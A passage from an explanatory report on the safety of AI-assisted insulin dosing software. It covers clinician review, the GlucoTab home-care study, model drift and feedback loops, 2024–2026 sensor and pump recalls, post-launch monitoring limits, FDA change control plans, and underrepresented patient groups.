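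A higher threshold would reduce the work but let larger changes through. Even at 30%, the algorithm could raise a basal dose from 20 to 26 units without anyone checking it.

The trial's reviewers approved all 50 changes without modification. The changes may all have been correct, or the reviewers may have had little reason or information to object. By the calculation used earlier for severe events, no rejections in 50 reviews is compatible with up to 5.8% of flagged changes being wrong, or 57 of the 990 flagged each week. A clinic could test its reviewers by occasionally adding recommendations it knows to be unsafe, without letting them reach patients, and counting how many the reviewers catch.

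### GlucoTab in home care

With GlucoTab, the rule-based system whose advice nurses in Austria followed closely, the nurse carries the tablet, so the patient needs no phone. The software calls for a physician only when it detects something unsafe, such as a low glucose reading. Lichtenegger and colleagues followed nine people with an average age of 77 through six months of ordinary care, three months with GlucoTab and six months after its removal.

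| | Before (6 months) | With GlucoTab (3 months) | After (6 months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Emergency admissions for diabetes | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Average morning glucose | 212 mg/dL | 171, then 150, then 145 mg/dL (by month) | 162 mg/dL |
| Readings from 70 to 180 mg/dL | 39.0% | 77.0% | 70.8% |
| Readings below 70 mg/dL | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.4% |

The absence of emergency admissions in the middle period is weaker evidence of improvement than it seems, because that period lasted three months, half as long as the others. At the earlier rate, the group would be expected to have 2.5 admissions in that time, with an 8% chance of none.

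The improvement in glucose is larger, but the study had no control group, and besides the introduction of GlucoTab, the nurses received training and study physicians prescribed a new insulin regimen. Seven of the nine people had been using premixed insulin, which combines basal (background) and mealtime insulin in a fixed proportion. During the GlucoTab period, all nine used basal insulin alone. After GlucoTab was removed, nobody returned to premixed insulin and most of the improvement remained, so the new regimen and the training may have mattered more than the software.

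Nurse visits for diabetes fell from 1.81 to 1.01 per person per day, largely because patients needed fewer glucose checks. That would be a substantial saving for a home care service. However, nurses also telephoned a diabetes clinic for advice during the GlucoTab period, and nobody counted the calls, so some of the work may have moved to the clinic.

### New devices, new drugs and feedback

A system that worked at launch can become less accurate without anyone changing it. People switch sensors, phone makers update their operating systems, and patients start new drugs. The McGill trial excluded anyone who had taken other diabetes drugs in the previous month, but in routine use someone might start semaglutide, which can slow stomach emptying. Their usual mealtime insulin dose might then act before the food is absorbed.

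A bolus calculator's settings can become wrong when a user switches to a newer insulin. Suppose the calculator assumes that insulin wears off evenly over five hours, but the new product wears off over four. Three hours after a 5-unit dose, the calculator subtracts 2 units as still active when only 1.25 remain. The next dose is 0.75 units too small, which leaves glucose 30 mg/dL too high at a correction factor of 40 mg/dL per unit.

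The system's own advice also changes the data it later learns from. Suppose software warns of high glucose before 100 meals, all of which would have led to high glucose without the warning. In 80 cases, the person responds by taking a walk, which the software does not record, and their glucose stays normal. A model retrained on these data will learn that such meals lead to high glucose only 20% of the time. It may then stop giving the warnings, and the high readings will return.

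Dosing advice creates a second kind of feedback. If nearly everyone takes the recommended dose, insulin again follows carbohydrate by a fixed rule, and new data provide little evidence of what a different dose would do. The McGill algorithm refits its model every week to data that its earlier settings helped to produce. It reduces the effect of this feedback by blending each new estimate with the current settings, but a persistent error in the sensor or the logs would still carry over from week to week.

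Developers can reduce both problems by recording what the software recommended, what the person did, and which software version and sensor they used. Without these records, nobody can later separate the effect of the advice from the effect of the meal.

### Recalls from 2024 to 2026

Glucose sensors, pumps and their apps have had several serious faults in routine use. The table lists the harms that companies had reported by the time of each notice.

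| Recall | Product | Fault | Reported harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Tandem's t:connect iPhone app | Drained the pump's battery | 224 injuries, no deaths |
| September 2024 | FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors | Read too high | 2 injuries, no deaths |
| February 2025 | Tandem pump software 7.9 | Misjudged glucose trends across gaps in sensor data | Not stated |
| August 2025 | Later versions, used with the Dexcom G7 | Could give an unexpected correction bolus | Not stated |
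| November 2025 | FreeStyle Libre 3 and 3 Plus sensors | Read too low | 860 serious injuries, 7 deaths |
| November 2026 | Tandem Mobi pumps | False blockage alarms stopped insulin | 1,248 serious injuries, no deaths |

The FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* associates the deaths with falsely low sensor readings, which can lead people to skip insulin or eat unnecessarily. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA flags Abbott glucose sensors after deaths, injuries* reports that the recall covered about 3 million sensors in the United States and that all seven deaths occurred elsewhere. About 60 of the injuries were in the United States, according to HealthDay's *Millions of Abbott Glucose Sensors Recalled After Faulty Readings Linked to Deaths*. That is roughly one reported injury per 50,000 sensors, but a regular wearer uses about 25 sensors a year, and many injuries probably go unreported.

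The previous year's Libre fault was the opposite one, with sensors that read too high, according to the FDA's *Continuous Glucose Monitoring (CGM) Sensor Recall*. epocrates' *FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors recalled* (2024) lists severe hypoglycaemia among the possible results. Dosing software that had learned to correct for one of these faults would have made the other worse.

Tandem's iPhone app did not calculate insulin doses, but a fault in it could stop insulin delivery by draining the pump's battery. The FDA's *Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc. Recalls Version 2.7 of the Apple iOS t:connect* explains that the app could crash and the phone would restart it repeatedly, using the pump's Bluetooth connection and draining its battery each time. Tandem released the faulty version on 12 February 2024 and soon offered a fix, but in August it warned that batteries might still be running down. A further correction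 followed on 20 August, more than six months after the original release.

Two of the faults did affect the insulin calculation. The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025) describes an error that occurred when the sensor lost its connection and glucose was above 255 mg/dL at the start or end of the gap. The pump could then give too much or too little insulin. This record covers only 85 Mobi pumps. The later fault, described in AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-0232-2026*, occurred only with the Dexcom G7 sensor, so a test with an older sensor would not have found it. PlainRecalls lists 122,958 affected units.

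False alarms caused the largest number of reported injuries. Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026) reports that some Mobi pumps detected a blockage that did not exist and suspended insulin until the user responded. Suspending insulin is a sensible reaction to a real blockage, but it is dangerous for someone who sleeps through the alarm. In a similar earlier fault, Mobi software could wrongly detect a motor failure, according to the FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction*. MedTech Dive reports that insulin delivery then stopped and that Tandem knew of four serious injuries.

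Security faults can also lead to a recall. *Lingo Biosensor App recall (Abbott Diabetes Care, Dec 2026)* (Recall Atlas, 2026) lists a security vulnerability and lost sensor connections in one of Abbott's glucose apps.

None of these notices concerns an error that a model learned from patient data. This is partly because few learned dosing systems are in wide use, so the lack of such notices is not evidence that these systems are safer. A new algorithm will also depend on the same sensors, batteries and phones that have caused most of the known harm.

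### What to monitor and when to stop

Rare harms are easier to detect when a system has many users, provided someone reports them. At the rate given earlier for type 1 diabetes, 10,000 users would have about 320 hospital visits and admissions for hypoglycaemia a year, or six a week. If an update raised that rate by a quarter, the excess would reach twice the ordinary random variation after about ten weeks. Asking users directly would reveal the increase sooner, because most episodes of severe hypoglycaemia don't appear in hospital records.

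Sensor data give earlier warnings. An operator should set limits before launch, and might choose ones like these:

| What to track | Example of a limit | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Missing data | A fifth of one person's week | Keep that person's current settings |
| Size of recommended changes | Twice the usual average after an update | Return to the previous version |
| Time below range for each sensor model | A rise of 1 percentage point | Pause advice for that model and check it against blood tests |
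| Severe lows and ketoacidosis | Any case the advice may have caused | Pause advice for similar users until the cause is known |

Retraining suits gradual change, such as a growing number of users who take semaglutide, once there are enough data about them. It is the wrong response to a fault, because a model retrained on falsely low Libre readings, for example, would underestimate how much insulin people need. The operator should find the fault and remove the affected data before deciding whether to change the model.

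If the cause is unknown and the possible harm is serious, the operator should withdraw the advice. Users then need a safe fallback. In the February 2025 recall, Tandem told people to switch off automatic adjustment and use the basal rates programmed into their pumps. That works only if those rates are still right. Someone whose pump has been adjusting their insulin for two years may not have reviewed the programmed rates in that time, so an operator should keep them up to date.

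### Updating under a change control plan

In the United States, a significant change to a cleared device normally needs a new submission to the FDA. Since December 2022, the law has let a company include a predetermined change control plan with its original submission. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can later make the changes described in it without a new submission. Under FDA guidance on AI devices, finalised in December 2024, the plan should include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

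A plan for a dosing app might allow the company to retrain its model twice a year on data from the same types of sensor. The protocol could require the new version to match the old one on a fixed set of test patients, including enough older people, and to recommend no dose that specialists consider dangerous. It could also require the company to release the new version to 500 users first and restore the old one if their time below range increased.

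The plan must keep the device within its intended use. A company could not use it to extend an app from type 2 to type 1 diabetes, for example, or to remove a requirement for clinician approval that the original clearance relied on. The plan also cannot cover unforeseen changes, such as a new sensor with unfamiliar errors.

A test on stored patient records can also miss faults like those in the recalls. The t:connect problem arose from how an app, a phone and a pump interacted over many hours. Each update therefore needs testing on the actual devices as well as on stored records.

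### Payment and continuity

An authorised product can still fail if its maker runs out of money. AspyreRx was a prescription app that delivered cognitive behavioural therapy to adults with type 2 diabetes. The FDA authorised it in July 2023, after a randomised trial in which it lowered HbA1c by about 0.4 percentage points compared with a control app. Its maker, Better Therapeutics, could not raise enough money to continue and laid off its staff in March 2024. Click Therapeutics later bought its assets.

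Losing a dosing system could cause an emergency, which is unlikely with a behavioural app. The McGill app's calculator works offline, but its weekly updates need an internet connection. If the operator closed, the app could keep recommending doses based on the last settings it received, even as the person's needs changed. A health service could require the operator to give several months' notice before closing, let users export their settings and make the app display the date of its last update.

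Payment has to cover this upkeep as well as the initial licence. The organisation that pays for the system may not be the one that saves money. If a home care service earns a fee for each visit, a system like GlucoTab could cut its income by reducing visits from 1.81 to 1.01 a day, while the insurer kept the saving. Unless the insurer shared that saving, the service would have little reason to adopt the software.

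### Who is left out

The people who could benefit most may be the least likely to have usable data. Nobody in GlyTwin's dataset had an HbA1c above 8.2%, whereas the average in the McGill trial was 8.6%. All but three people in GlyTwin's dataset were White, and those three were Hispanic. Ethnicity is one of the model's inputs, so for a Black or Asian patient the software would have to use a category absent from its training data.

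GlyTwin's recommendations passed the emulator's test 97.2% of the time for women and 81.9% for men. With only seven people in the test group, one or two of them could account for the difference.

The McGill trial was more inclusive. About a third of its participants were not White, and 33 of the 84 took fixed mealtime doses instead of counting carbohydrate. However, only seven participants were Black, too few to show whether the algorithm worked equally well for them. The researchers supplied sensors and lent phones to people whose own were incompatible. An ordinary service that did neither would exclude people who could not afford sensors or a compatible phone.

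Monitoring after launch will not quickly fill this gap. Suppose a group makes up 3% of the 10,000 users. If its rate of hospital visits and admissions for hypoglycaemia rose by a quarter, it would take nearly seven years to distinguish the increase from random variation, compared with ten weeks for the same rise among all users. Developers therefore need to recruit small groups in greater proportion than their share of the population before launch, and to review each severe episode in these groups afterwards.
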